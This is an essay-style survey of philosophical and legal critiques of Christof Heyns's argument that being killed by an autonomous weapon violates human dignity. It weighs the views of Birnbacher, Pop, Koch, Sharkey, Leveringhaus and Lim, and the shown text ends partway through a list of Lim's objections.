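# Critiques of the human-dignity argument against autonomous weapons

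## The claim that being killed by a machine violates human dignity

The human-dignity argument against autonomous weapons holds that a machine that decides to kill a person wrongs that person, even when the law of war permits the killing and the machine aims better than any soldier. Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer and the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions from 2010 to 2016, gave the argument its best-known form. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners for a ban have since taken it up. Rosert and Sauer's *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* lists other objections to these weapons, including arms races, the risk of escalation and operational failures that cascade at machine speed. Better engineering or diplomacy might resolve those problems, but it would not answer the dignity argument, which objects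 to a machine making the decision at all.

### Weapons, law and control

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense defines the term in almost these words, and a group of government experts meeting under UN auspices agreed on a similar definition in 2026, as Lundgren and Wood (2026) report in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. This definition covers machines that armed forces have used for decades, such as the American Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun that detects incoming missiles and shoots them down. The dignity argument concerns only weapons that select people as targets, since destroying a missile violates no one's dignity.

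International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs whom the parties to a war may attack and by what means. Its rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians, and its rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain. Neither rule protects enemy combatants. Unless they are wounded or surrendering, soldiers may kill them for belonging to the other side's forces, without showing that they threaten anyone at that moment. Civilians are also lawful targets while they take a direct part in the fighting.

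Much of the debate uses "meaningful human control", a phrase proposed by the British organisation Article 36, to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. It means that a person exercises enough judgement over the use of force to be its real decision-maker and answer for it. How much is enough remains unsettled. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Heyns suggests that programming the weapon and keeping a power to override it might suffice, if there is time to use that power. He imagines a weapon that enters a building with civilians inside, finds one military commander whom a human has already identified, and attacks only him. Heyns thinks this could count as meaningful control because a person chose the target, the space is confined and the strike comes soon after launch. He argues only against weapons that lack such control, which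 he calls fully autonomous. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026) reports that their diplomats could not agree in November 2026 on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

### Two questions

Heyns organises the debate around two questions. One, "Can they do it?", is whether autonomous weapons can keep to the rules of distinction and proportionality at least as well as humans do. He suggests a test modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. Experts would compare the results of attacks and try to tell which ones a machine carried out. Machines that consistently match or beat the humans would pass.

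Heyns takes seriously the possibility that robots could comply with the law of war. He calls human compliance "appallingly low" and sees some advantages in robots. A frightened soldier who meets an unknown figure may shoot at once, whereas a robot can move closer and hold its fire until someone fires on it. He is more doubtful about proportionality, which lawyers explain through notions such as common sense and good faith that nobody knows how to program. Even so, he expects machines to comply in more situations as the technology improves.

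Heyns asks "Should they do it?" even of machines that aim well and whose mistakes someone answers for, which many people would find unobjectionable. Disputes about accuracy concern people whom the law protects, such as a civilian whom a sensor mistakes for a fighter. A weapon that made no errors would still kill lawful targets, along with civilians whose deaths the proportionality rule tolerates, and Heyns's question concerns them. Few people have much sympathy for an enemy combatant, since he is liable to attack anyway. Heyns replies that a person who has lost the law's protection against attack keeps his other rights, including dignity, so the law may permit a person to kill him without permitting a machine to make that decision.

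Heyns draws a partial parallel with capital punishment. Even where international law tolerates execution, it prohibits certain methods, such as stoning. He admits that the parallel is loose, because a rocket kills the same way whether a human or a computer launches it. The only difference is who or what decided to launch it, and proponents of the dignity argument have to show that this difference matters morally.

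### From the 2013 report to the "dignified life"

The argument began in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013), where paragraphs 89 to 97 discuss taking human beings out of the decision to kill without using the word "dignity". Heyns started by observing that legal and moral codes assume a human decision-maker wherever life is at stake. People let machines judge line calls in sport, but not criminal cases. He cited the Martens Clause, the treaty provision that keeps people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule applies. The later argument depends on his next claim, that even if the weapons comply with the law and save lives on balance, it may still be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill, enemy fighters included. If it is, no level of technical competence can justify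 their use.

He gave only brief reasons in 2013. He argued that a human being somewhere must make the decision to kill and take responsibility for each life lost. He added that soldiers can show compassion beyond what the law demands, while machines built to meet only the legal minimum cannot. He also repeated the philosopher Robert Sparrow's claim that deploying such weapons treats people like "vermin".

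In *Autonomous weapons systems*, whose subtitle refers to living a dignified life and dying a dignified death, Heyns (2016) described autonomous weapons as a further step in removing attackers from the battlefield. Drones had already let attackers be physically absent. Autonomous weapons would let them be psychologically absent too, because a computer would decide when and against whom to use force.

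By 2017 Heyns had given his argument a legal structure. Human rights law forbids the "arbitrary" taking of life, and he argues that a killing on which no human has deliberated is inherently arbitrary, however accurate it is. The deeper value it offends, he says, is dignity, and here he draws on African human rights law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognises dignity as a right, but the main global treaty on civil and political rights mentions it only in passing and the European Convention on Human Rights does not list it. Article 5 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights gives every individual a right to respect for the dignity inherent in a human being. In a 2015 general comment, the African Commission, which oversees the Charter, combined this right with the right to life and concluded that together they protect a "dignified life". It appealed to a communal idea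 found across the continent, that the value of one person's life is tied to the value of others' lives.

The Charter binds only African states, but Heyns uses it as the clearest statement of a principle that he believes underlies human rights law and the law of war everywhere. If he is correct, the right to life protects more than biological survival, and a weapon can violate it in ways that the number of deaths does not show. He also uses this point to begin answering those who say that autonomous weapons would save lives.

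### The five strands

Heyns does not number his reasons, and they run into one another in his text. They are easier to assess apart.

**(1) The target becomes an object.** Heyns sees dignity as centrally the idea that nobody may treat a human being as a thing, whether useful, as in slavery, or worthless, as in many massacres. He argues that an autonomous weapon reduces its target to digits. It would have killed anyone who produced the same readings, so one death is indistinguishable from the next. Heyns cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's phrase "equal concern and respect", and takes it to mean that others must treat each of us as a separate and irreplaceable individual. In his view, a machine cannot do this because it does not understand what a life is worth. He grants that some soldiers don't either, but argues that a human being can have this understanding and a machine, by its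 nature, never will. Bystanders fare even worse than targets on this account, since they die merely for being in the way.

**(2) The target loses any chance, or hope, of mercy.** When human beings fight, the law must permit an attack and a person must judge it warranted in the particular case. Sometimes a person holds back from a lawful attack. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a damaged Allied B-17 bomber and escorted it to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross. A fully autonomous weapon removes that human judgment. Heyns argues that some people will then die whom a person would have spared, and that everyone else within reach of such weapons will lose the hope of being spared. He concedes that most targets in modern war never get a real chance to appeal to anyone, but the possibility has never quite disappeared, and he thinks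 that people need it. To those who say that the dead cannot care what killed them, he can reply that the harm to dignity falls on the living, who know what may be coming.

**(3) Nobody deliberates about this person.** Heyns compares autonomous weapons to the mandatory death penalty, under which judges must impose death on every defendant who meets criteria set by statute. Human rights lawyers widely regard such statutes as a violation of the right to life, because no judge can consider whether the particular defendant has to die. Whoever programs or activates a fully autonomous weapon is in the legislature's position, deciding in advance about people and circumstances they cannot yet know. The analogy suits Heyns's purpose well because a mandatory sentence would be objectionable even if it condemned only defendants whom a careful judge would have condemned anyway. Heyns sees the same fault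 in a German law, struck down in 2006, that allowed the defence minister to have hijacked airliners shot down. He requires a human to deliberate somewhere in the chain of decisions that produces an attack, but not before every shot.

**(4) Nobody bears the moral burden of the death.** Soldiers don't answer in court for lawful killings, but each death still weighs on somebody's conscience. Heyns believes that this burden restrains whole societies over time. People who have lived through war teach their children what harm it did, and the leaders who made the main military decisions of the world wars later founded the United Nations. He fears that if machines do the killing, fewer people will have reason to work to prevent the next war. This part of the argument is a forecast about decades or centuries, and there is little evidence for it. The founding of the United Nations had many causes,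 and Heyns cannot show how much the commanders' consciences contributed.

**(5) Those in whose name the machine kills lose their moral agency.** On this understanding, dignity includes the ability to make moral choices and to be responsible for their results. A people gives up some of that ability when its machines decide whom to kill. The idea is absent from the 2013 paragraphs, and Heyns gives it only a few sentences in 2017. He notes that autonomous weapons under meaningful human control might instead enhance people's dignity by giving them more command over the results of their actions.

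### What Asaro, Ulgen and Human Rights Watch add

Much of strand (3) comes from *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) by Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology whom Heyns cited in his UN report. Asaro argues that the legal requirements of distinction and proportionality impose a duty to consider the lives at stake, which only a human being can discharge, rather than sorting rules that a programmer could copy into code. A commander may delegate authority over lethal force to a subordinate, who is also a responsible agent, and must then supervise him. Nobody can delegate that authority to a machine, because a machine is not a responsible agent. Asaro compares this with due process, which he understands as the right to question whether a rule fits one's own case and to appeal to human understanding.

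Asaro therefore argues that even if a machine could tell civilians from fighters better than any soldier, it should advise soldiers rather than replace them. He also thinks it isn't enough for a human to press the button, because a poorly trained operator who approves a stream of targets without time to think may be "no better than an automaton". No treaty states the requirement Asaro finds in the law, which he calls implicit. He infers it from rules that presuppose human readers, and asks states to write it down.

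Others have put the argument in Kantian terms. For Immanuel Kant, a person has unconditional worth and may never be treated as a mere object. Ariadna Pop, in *Autonomous weapon systems: a threat to human dignity?* (2018), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, quotes Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who hold that anyone who leaves the choice to kill a person to a program has given up on the idea of human dignity. The international lawyer Ozlem Ulgen, in *Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons* (2020), separates two ideas of dignity in Kant. One is a status that carries rights and duties, and she argues that the weapons deny the equality of persons and weaken the duty not to harm others. The other is respectful treatment, which she thinks an army fails to give when it replaces human combatants with machines. Her argument covers more weapons than Heyns's, including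 semi-autonomous systems such as remotely controlled drones, where a human operator still takes part in the decision.

Human Rights Watch has expanded its version of the claim over the years. In 2014, its *Shaking the Foundations* based the claim on comprehension alone, arguing that an inanimate machine cannot understand the value of a life or the significance of its loss. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), published jointly with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, starts from the general principle that whether a killing respects dignity depends on the process behind it, which needs an actor who understands what a life is worth. The concern would therefore remain even if the weapons made no errors. The report argues that machines fail this standard because they cannot value life, lack the compassion that makes most people resist killing, and work by turning people into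 data points before any decision about anyone's life is at hand.

Human Rights Watch mostly repeats Heyns's argument, often in his own words, but puts more weight on compassion as a restraint on the attacker and little on the victim's hope. It differs from him more in the remedy it proposes, a treaty that would prohibit both autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and all autonomous weapons that target people. That treaty would ban the machine that searches a building for one commander, which Heyns thought might be acceptable.

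## Whose dignity is at stake, and in what sense of the word

Heyns and his allies argue that autonomous weapons injure the dignity of the people they kill, everyone who lives within their reach, and the people in whose name they kill. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, asked which of these people, if any, have a real complaint.

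Birnbacher begins by explaining why the concept of human dignity has succeeded. Since 1948 it has let political opponents agree on a text that each interprets differently, and it has given constitutions an absolute founding principle. Its content also grows, because lawyers connect dignity with basic rights and extend the list of those rights as new threats appear, including technological ones. On this account, a new weapon could violate dignity in a new way, but anyone who claims that it does has to show whose right it infringes.

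### Birnbacher's complaint about inflation

Amanda Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, summarizes a chapter in which Birnbacher objects to what he calls "inflationary" uses of dignity. These include applying it to the human species, and he holds that only individuals have dignity. People who say that leaving the decision to kill to a machine offends human dignity, without naming anyone whose dignity it offends, seem to mean the dignity of humankind.

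Sharkey, who credits an anonymous reviewer with the point, replies that the claim doesn't have to be about the human species as a whole. Each time someone delegates a decision to kill to a machine, the delegation may wrong the particular person who dies. Heyns could readily accept this version, since he insists that every target is irreplaceable, but it leaves open what the wrong consists of.

Others defend collective dignity directly. Sharkey cites Nora Jacobson, who interviewed marginalised people and health and human rights workers and concluded that discrimination and exclusion can harm the dignity of a whole group. Chengeta (2016), in *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate*, argues from ubuntu, the African idea that "I am because we are", that letting robots decide who lives or dies is an affront to dignity. Neither argument fully answers Birnbacher. Jacobson's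 groups have outsiders who look down on them, whereas the human species has no outsiders except perhaps the machines, which do not look down on anyone. Under ubuntu, a person has dignity through relations with others, but the dignity still belongs to that person. Micha Werner, whom Sharkey also discusses, accepts that a collective can have rights and duties but doubts that it helps to call them collective rather than individual. Defenders of the human-dignity argument lose little by giving up collective dignity, since human rights law mostly protects individuals.

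Birnbacher also complains that some writers equate dignity with the whole of morality. If every immoral act violates dignity, calling a weapon undignified adds nothing to calling it wrong. Similarly, Lim (2019) says in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question. Heyns does give reasons, but in his 2017 article he stretches the word "dignity" to cover hope, the manner of a person's death and the imbalance between an army of robots and an army of mortals.

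The word "dignity" is also stretched to mean revulsion. Heyns would partly admit to using it this way. He argues that people's strong reactions to these weapons can't be ignored, because law protects "deeply engrained psychological concerns" as well as logic. Patrick Lin (2015), in *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?*, an essay adapted from his testimony to a UN meeting, warns that appeals to dignity can be reduced to a "yuck" factor. People once objected to organ transplants and blood transfusions because of the same reaction. Disgust may be a reason to check whether these weapons wrong anyone, but it doesn't show what the wrong would be.

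### The search for a victim

To give the word definite content, Birnbacher offers a "tentative" list of five rights that dignity implies:

- not to suffer severe humiliation and public contempt
- to have a minimum of freedom of action and decision
- to receive support in severe need
- to have a minimum quality of life and relief from suffering
- not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends, without consent and with severe harm or the risk of it

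Dignity guarantees only the minimum of each. Birnbacher then looks for someone whose rights an autonomous weapon infringes.

He sets combatants aside early, reasoning that they know what war involves and may be able to opt out, whereas civilians usually can't remove themselves from the fighting. This step looks weak, and it matters a great deal because Heyns's argument is chiefly about lawful targets. A conscript who would go to prison for refusing to serve has not agreed to anything. Even a volunteer who accepts that the enemy may shoot him hasn't obviously accepted every method of killing, and the law still protects him from poison and blinding lasers. Rosert and Sauer raise a related worry about campaigners who rest their case on the danger to civilians, finding it "normatively troubling" to suggest that attacks on combatants are acceptable as long as civilians are unharmed.

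Heyns calls it demeaning to give machines the power of life and death, but according to Sharkey, Birnbacher thinks autonomous weapons demean or humiliate civilians only through the mental pain and suffering they cause. Lim adds that if dignity is subjective, it seems irrelevant whether a human or a machine applies the force.

International courts have also tended to treat killing and degrading someone as separate wrongs. Dan Saxon's doctoral dissertation at Leiden, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016), collects the cases. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2001 that murder in itself is not an outrage upon personal dignity. Judges at the International Criminal Court gave examples of such outrages, including forcing victims to dance naked on a table and burying corpses in latrine pits. Saxon concludes that what matters is how we are treated and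 why, rather than who or what treats us that way.

The example of the corpses is a problem for Birnbacher, though, because the court's rules allow for outrages against victims who are dead or unaware of what is happening. If someone can violate a person's dignity without that person feeling humiliated, Birnbacher can't dismiss Heyns's claim merely because a missile's victims don't feel degraded by its software.

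Birnbacher does find one violation of dignity, that of civilians under threat from autonomous weapons. They may live in such dread that they lose even a minimal quality of life, and Sharkey compares this mental pain to torture. Birnbacher expects this dread because usually only one side has the weapons, people on the ground can't predict or understand what they will do, and the machines are bad at telling fighters from civilians and at judging proportionality. Whoever deploys the weapons also uses the civilians as means to ends that are not their own.

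This concession is not enough to support Heyns's argument. Some of the dread comes from the machines' mistakes, so more accurate machines would reduce it, but Heyns's argument has to hold however accurate they become. Birnbacher's reasoning also applies to drones and remote-controlled missiles. Finally, dread depends on what people expect. A machine that struck once, without warning, where nobody had heard of such weapons would cause no dread beforehand, but Heyns would object to it just as strongly.

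### What the German court decided about the hijackers

Heyns likens autonomous weapons to a German legal provision that allowed the state to shoot down hijacked airliners. It followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a 2003 incident in which a man in a light aircraft threatened to crash into the European Central Bank in Frankfurt. According to Heyns, the Federal Constitutional Court declared the provision void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, partly because shooting down the plane would violate the dignity of "those on board".

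The court held, more narrowly, that the state would be treating the crew and passengers as mere objects by killing them as a means to save others. It called the idea that people consent to this by boarding a plane "an entirely preposterous fiction", and it held that their dignity counts in full even if they have only minutes to live. If only attackers are on board, it said, shooting the plane down does not violate their right to respect, because holding them to the consequences of their choices treats them as responsible subjects. The court also voided the provision for those planes, but only because the federal government had no constitutional power to use military weapons in such a case.

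For lawful targets, then, the judgment if anything weighs against Heyns's conclusion, but only weakly. The court was dealing with operations outside war, and it stressed that hijackers can save themselves at any moment by turning away, which an enemy soldier asleep in his barracks cannot do. Civilian bystanders seem more like the passengers, but the comparison is still poor, because the court objected to killing innocent people deliberately, while the proportionality rule tolerates only deaths that are incidental to an attack on something else.

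Heyns also reads the case as a warning against deciding on deaths in advance, and the judgment gives this some support. The court worried that ministers would act on suspicion, since nobody on the ground can be sure what is happening in a hijacked cockpit. But the statute required the minister or a deputy to give the order in each case, and the court still found a violation, so its objection can't have been to a lack of human deliberation.

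Lin discussed the same judgment in his testimony and conceded that the parallel "might not be obvious", because critics of autonomous weapons aren't objecting to the sacrifice of innocents. He still thought there was a looser parallel, because computers treat people as numbers and German law, as he reads it, forbids the state to do that.

### Pop's dilemma

Birnbacher explains dignity through rights. Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, instead asks what dignity is, and argues that neither of the main philosophical answers supports the dignity argument against autonomous weapons.

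Dignity as value comes from Kant, who grounded it in autonomy, meaning the capacity to recognise universal moral principles and act on them. Later writers often use autonomy more loosely to mean the ability to make one's own choices, as Pop does. Killing someone against his will destroys that ability, so killing with an autonomous weapon certainly violates dignity in this sense, but so does killing with an air strike, a drone or an ordinary gun. Pop says she cannot see what argument would single out autonomous weapons and has found no satisfactory one in the literature.

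Pop hasn't shown that dignity as value condemns all weapons alike. She takes the offence to be damage to a person's agency, and every fatal weapon does the same damage. But Kant's rule against treating people as mere objects concerns how one person regards another in acting, and this can differ between two killings that do equal damage. The German court relied on such a difference when it said that the state could shoot down hijackers without making objects of them. A Kantian could say the same of a soldier who kills an armed enemy, though Pop can then fairly ask why sending a machine is different.

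Dignity as status comes from rank and office. Jeremy Waldron, its best-known modern defender, argues that we now try to give every human being something of the respect once reserved for the nobility. Applied to autonomous weapons, the argument is that a machine ranks below a human being, so a machine that kills a person denies him the deference his rank demands. Pop sees three difficulties with this. First, opponents of the weapons usually appeal to dignity as value rather than as status. Second, the argument implies that death by an animal, a bacterium or a virus also violates dignity, which she finds counter-intuitive. Third, its proponents must explain why an artificially intelligent machine necessarily ranks below a human being, or the argument amounts to a preference for our own species.

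The complaint about what opponents usually say doesn't apply to Ulgen, who reads Kantian dignity partly as a status. The virus is a more interesting problem, but it probably doesn't defeat the status reading, because only a being capable of showing respect can wrongly withhold it. On this view, dignity as a status rules out only killings that people arrange. A general who starves a pack of dogs and releases them into a village insults the villagers, whereas a stray dog that kills one of them does not.

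Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, gives an example that fits the repaired argument. A university buys a derelict building full of disease-carrying vermin and sends in an autonomous robot to kill them. Most people would see nothing wrong with that and might prefer it to sending in workers, but many would balk if the robot's targets were human, however well it aimed. Kahn suggests, without trying to prove it, that using the robot on people expresses contempt for them, and that contempt would come from whoever sent the robot.

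But people already kill with things that rank below their victims. Lin observes that nobody asks a bullet, a guided missile or a war dog to be respectful, though a dog's mind is closer to ours than any machine's. A defender therefore has to narrow the principle again, so that it applies only when people leave the choice of victim to something of lower rank. The narrower principle no longer rules out bullets, but it comes very close to restating the conclusion. The defender still needs a separate reason why choosing the victim, unlike the other steps in a killing, requires a being of equal rank.

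Pop's question about the machine's rank also remains. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, recasts the dispute as one about violence by non-conscious machines against conscious beings. Consciousness would explain the difference in rank without appeal to species, but the objection would then not apply to a conscious machine.

### Koch on recognising the victim

*Human Dignity and "Autonomous" Robotics* (Bernhard Koch, 2024), an article in the journal *Ethics and Armed Forces*, also treats consciousness as central. Koch, who directs a Catholic peace research institute in Hamburg, starts from Kant's distinction between the noumenal person, the moral self that nobody can observe, and the phenomenal person, who appears to our senses. Philosophers in the Socratic tradition held that only a person's own choices can affect his dignity, so other people cannot violate it. Yet nearly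 everyone thinks that the guards who sexually humiliated and photographed prisoners at Abu Ghraib violated the prisoners' dignity. If dignity instead belongs to the phenomenal person, precise machines might even be an improvement, since cruder weapons often leave people to die slowly and in full view.

Koch tries to solve this problem with the idea of recognition. He would let a robot take out his appendix if robots did it more successfully than surgeons. But killing, unlike surgery, is final and doesn't serve the interests of the person killed, so he argues that whoever kills should at least be aware of killing a human being. A machine without consciousness can't be aware of this, and Koch writes that for such a machine, killing a person is no different from moving stones or potatoes. He locates the wrong in using a technology that circumvents recognition, and doesn't make the victim's dignity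 depend on anyone recognising it. This gives the kind of reason that the repaired status reading lacked. It also explains why the bullet is different, since the soldier who fires it can be aware that he is killing a human being.

Koch allows that someone could fight an autonomous weapon without losing dignity, as a bullfighter fights a bull, because he would have sought the risk. Part of the trouble with autonomous weapons is that they impose the risk on people. This gives some support to Birnbacher's idea that consent matters, but a conscript, unlike a bullfighter, has not chosen to face the danger.

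Koch admits that his argument rests on an intuition and "probably stands on shaky ground". He says one could still insist that nothing in the empirical world touches the noumenal person, which would make the command not to violate other people's dignity meaningless. The German court's answer is that nobody can lose their dignity, but others can violate the right to respect that follows from it. On this view, a torturer violates his victim's right to respect even though the victim keeps their dignity.

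A more serious problem is that Koch treats the machine as the killer. If the killer is the commander who launched it, he usually knows that it will kill human beings, and it is not clear that he has circumvented anything. To answer this objection, Koch would have to show that the killer must recognise the particular victim, or must do so at the moment of the attack.

### The dignity of the people who use the weapons

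The Socratic view fits well with Heyns's claim that people who let machines kill for them give up their own moral agency. If only our own choices can diminish us, the dignity most obviously at risk is that of the weapons' users. Koch ends by suggesting that we risk "acting without dignity ourselves" when we outsource decisions about killing to algorithms. He rejects the reply that soldiers in conventional wars seldom recognise their enemies' humanity either. He says this would make nonsense of *Innere Führung*, the German armed forces' programme of leadership and civic education, which asks soldiers to engage with the idea of dignity.

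Saxon argues that autonomous weapons harm only the dignity of the living people who hand over "the fundamental right and responsibility to think" about grave decisions. He denies that a lawful killing by a machine violates the dignity of the person killed. Besides the court rulings, he points out that the law of war has never obliged soldiers to give their victims a reason. He is also unpersuaded by Asaro's objection that algorithms preclude moral growth, since he thinks the nature of many human beings precludes it too.

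Saxon bases his argument on speed. As weapons react faster, soldiers have less time to notice that circumstances have changed and to step in. They also get fewer chances to reflect on experience, which is how people develop judgment. Investigators could read the machine's records afterwards, but Saxon thinks the meaning of the decision would be lost. He considers the objection that people already trust autopilots, and that a spacecraft had recently flown past Pluto on its own. He answers that those machines follow mechanical rules, while a weapon would have to apply values that sometimes conflict. He accepts that machines could spare soldiers terrible memories, and that keeping humans in charge may sometimes lead to more deaths. He still thinks delegating the decision sacrifices too much, except in extraordinary circumstances.

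Much of this is a prediction about human skills and only partly matches the definition of an autonomous weapon. The commander of a slow autonomous weapon has plenty of time to think, while Asaro's hurried operator has almost none, even though he formally makes each decision.

Giving up a decision also probably doesn't violate the dignity of the person who gives it up. The relevant item on Birnbacher's list is a minimum of freedom of action and decision, and a commander who chooses to launch an autonomous weapon is using that freedom. A subordinate ordered to stand by while the machine works has a better complaint, though soldiers ordered to fire don't decide much either. Citizens have never picked individual targets, so they would lose only the assurance that one of their own does. That loss may matter to them, but it falls far short of the wrongs on Birnbacher's list. If only the users'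 dignity is at stake, the target, whom Heyns set out to defend, has no complaint of his own.

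## Whether killing by machine adds a wrong that other killing lacks

A soldier killed by an autonomous weapon has a distinct complaint only if being killed by a machine wrongs him in a way that being shot by an enemy soldier would not. Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, concludes that autonomous weapons violate human dignity but "are not unique in this respect". If that means they add no distinct wrong, Heyns's argument fails, but Sharkey's reasons don't show that they add none.

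### Sharkey's four questions

Sharkey first identifies many ways that autonomous weapons threaten dignity, including those that Heyns, Ulgen and Birnbacher give. She adds one based on the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that a life worthy of human dignity requires. Sharkey thinks the weapons would damage at least four of them: living a life of normal length, moving about freely, developing emotionally without constant fear, and having control over one's environment.

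Sharkey's second question is whether talk of dignity helps campaigners. She thinks it can, because people react strongly to the word even when they can't define it, but she sees its vagueness as a drawback. When scientists called for a boycott of the South Korean university KAIST over a weapons laboratory, the university's president promised to do no research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Sharkey points out that this promise could mean giving up all military research, or only research on weapons that break the law of war.

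Third, she asks whether autonomous weapons violate dignity in a way that other weapons do not, and gives three possible answers. One is that all war violates dignity, so a rifle does too. Another is that dignity is violated by any weapon that causes extreme suffering or humiliation, which would include chemical and nuclear weapons. The last is that only autonomous weapons cross a moral line, because they cannot understand or value the lives they take.

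Her fourth question is how much dignity should matter in the case against the weapons. She answers that the dignity argument works best alongside others. She supports a ban, and the argument against the weapons that convinces her most is that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants.

Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons are not unique, pointing to other weapons that cause pain and suffering. This is the second answer, and it is compatible with the third, which she reports but doesn't refute. Two acts can cause the same loss even though one involves an additional wrong. For example, a burglar who robs his own brother takes the same television any other burglar would, but he also betrays him. Nussbaum's list can't settle the matter either, because it covers what victims lose, and a soldier who is killed loses his life whether a person or a machine selected him.

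Sharkey also mentions technologies outside war, such as robots that take over the whole care of an old person. These examples do not affect whether killing by machine adds a distinct wrong, because that depends on a comparison with an otherwise identical killing under human control. If machines offend dignity whenever they decide important things about people, then a machine that decides to kill adds that offence to the killing, as Heyns claims.

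### One soldier, five deaths

Suppose a soldier who is a lawful target could be killed by the same blast in any of five ways. A pilot sees him and fires. A gunner shells his position without seeing anyone. He steps on a mine. An officer takes a few seconds to approve a machine's proposal to attack him. An autonomous weapon selects him. He suffers equally in each case, so any difference must lie in how he came to be the one who died.

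The table shows how far Heyns's complaints about the target's treatment apply in each case. It splits his complaint that the target becomes an object into two parts. The first is that anyone else in the same place would have died instead, and the second is that whatever selected the target does not understand what a life is worth. The last row is Heyns's own example of a weapon sent into a building to kill one commander whom a human has already identified.

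| How he dies | Anyone in his place would do | Selected without understanding | No chance of mercy | Nobody deliberates about him | Nobody bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sees him and fires | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Gunner shells his position | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| He steps on a mine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Officer approves in seconds | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |
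| Autonomous weapon selects him | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Weapon hunts a named commander | No | Partly | Mostly | No | No |

Some of these entries are debatable. For example, the pilot would probably have fired at any enemy soldier he saw, but he can at least notice something about this one. Still, no complaint applies only to the autonomous weapon. The mine has the same entry as the weapon for every complaint, and the only clear difference between the weapon and the shelling is in the entry for understanding.

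### The gunner's shell

The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus uses a similar comparison against the dignity argument in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry* (2022). Whoever programs a weapon to attack enemy combatants makes what he calls the macro-choice, while the machine makes only a "micro-choice" to attack one combatant rather than another. He compares being killed by the machine with being killed by a mortar shell, which kills whoever is near where it lands. In both cases the victim dies because he is a combatant in the wrong place. Leveringhaus concludes that either all such killing threatens dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of it does.

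This is a good answer to the complaint that anyone else would have done just as well. It is a less decisive answer to the complaint about deliberation. Heyns allows deliberation to happen before the attack, but only if the person deliberating knows the circumstances. The gunner's commander believes enemy soldiers are in that position now. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon may not know where, when or whom it will strike. Someone who lays a mine knows even less, since it may kill years later.

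So Heyns can condemn many autonomous weapons without condemning artillery, but they differ from artillery only in degree. For example, a weapon that searches one trench for ten minutes is closer to a shell than to a mine.

In Heyns's building example, a person has already chosen the commander as the target, but the machine that finds him understands nothing about his life, and nobody can spare him out of pity unless someone uses the override in time. If Heyns would allow this weapon, then neither the machine's incomprehension nor the lack of last-minute mercy is enough to violate dignity. His case against other autonomous weapons then rests mostly on the lack of deliberation.

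### Whether anyone is owed a chance of mercy

In *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots* (2016), Adam Saxton, then a research intern at a Washington think tank, doubts that a soldier has any claim to mercy. He considers compassion towards an enemy praiseworthy but beyond what morality requires in war. He asks whether infantrymen killed by machine guns in the First World War died with more dignity than soldiers whom autonomous machine guns might kill in future. He thinks a weapon does not violate dignity "due solely to the weapon's autonomy".

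Heyns could reply that the soldier has a claim to a chance of mercy, though not to mercy itself. Similarly, under international human rights law, a prisoner sentenced to death has a right to ask for a pardon but no right to receive one. But soldiers under shellfire have never had such a chance, so if soldiers are owed one, artillery has always violated their dignity too.

Even so, mercy may be the most promising of Heyns's reasons. *Bez prawa do litości* (2020), an article in the Polish journal *Etyka*, reviews four arguments from dignity and concludes that only the argument from the absence of mercy is valid and does not reduce to another kind of argument against the weapons.

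Haiden questions whether machines rule out mercy. A machine programmed to hold its fire when people throw down their arms might be safer to surrender to than a human, who could torture or kill his prisoners. But this argument covers only people who surrender. The German pilot who spared the damaged bomber in 1943 held back from an enemy who was still a lawful target, which is the kind of restraint Heyns fears losing.

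Leveringhaus tries to explain the value of such restraint without using the idea of dignity. He argues that human agency includes being able to refuse an order to kill, and soldiers have often held their fire. An autonomous weapon will attack once it has selected someone. Even a bomber crew high above its target has to decide whether to release the bombs. This does distinguish the autonomous weapon from the shelling, because the gunner can refuse to fire, though not out of pity for a man he can't see. But Leveringhaus holds that the loss of human agency does not violate any duty owed to the target and could be justified if enough lives were saved.

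### Killing without understanding

In the table, the clearest difference between the shelling and the autonomous weapon is that the gunner understands what killing is. Lim examines whether this sort of difference can support the dignity argument, which he sets out in three steps: (1) anyone killed by an autonomous weapon is killed disrespectfully; (2) killing someone disrespectfully is wrong; (3) therefore, killing by an autonomous weapon is wrong. The first step assumes what it should prove unless its defenders can name something that makes killing respectful and that humans have but machines lack.

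Lim thinks the natural candidate is emotion, since a being that feels nothing may be unable to grasp how serious it is to kill. He raises several objections:

- Soldiers vary in how much they feel, and in the heat of battle they rarely have time to feel the gravity of what they are doing.
- Emotions also mislead people. In Iraq in 2007 an American helicopter gunner mistook a journalist's camera for a gun and killed a group of unarmed people.
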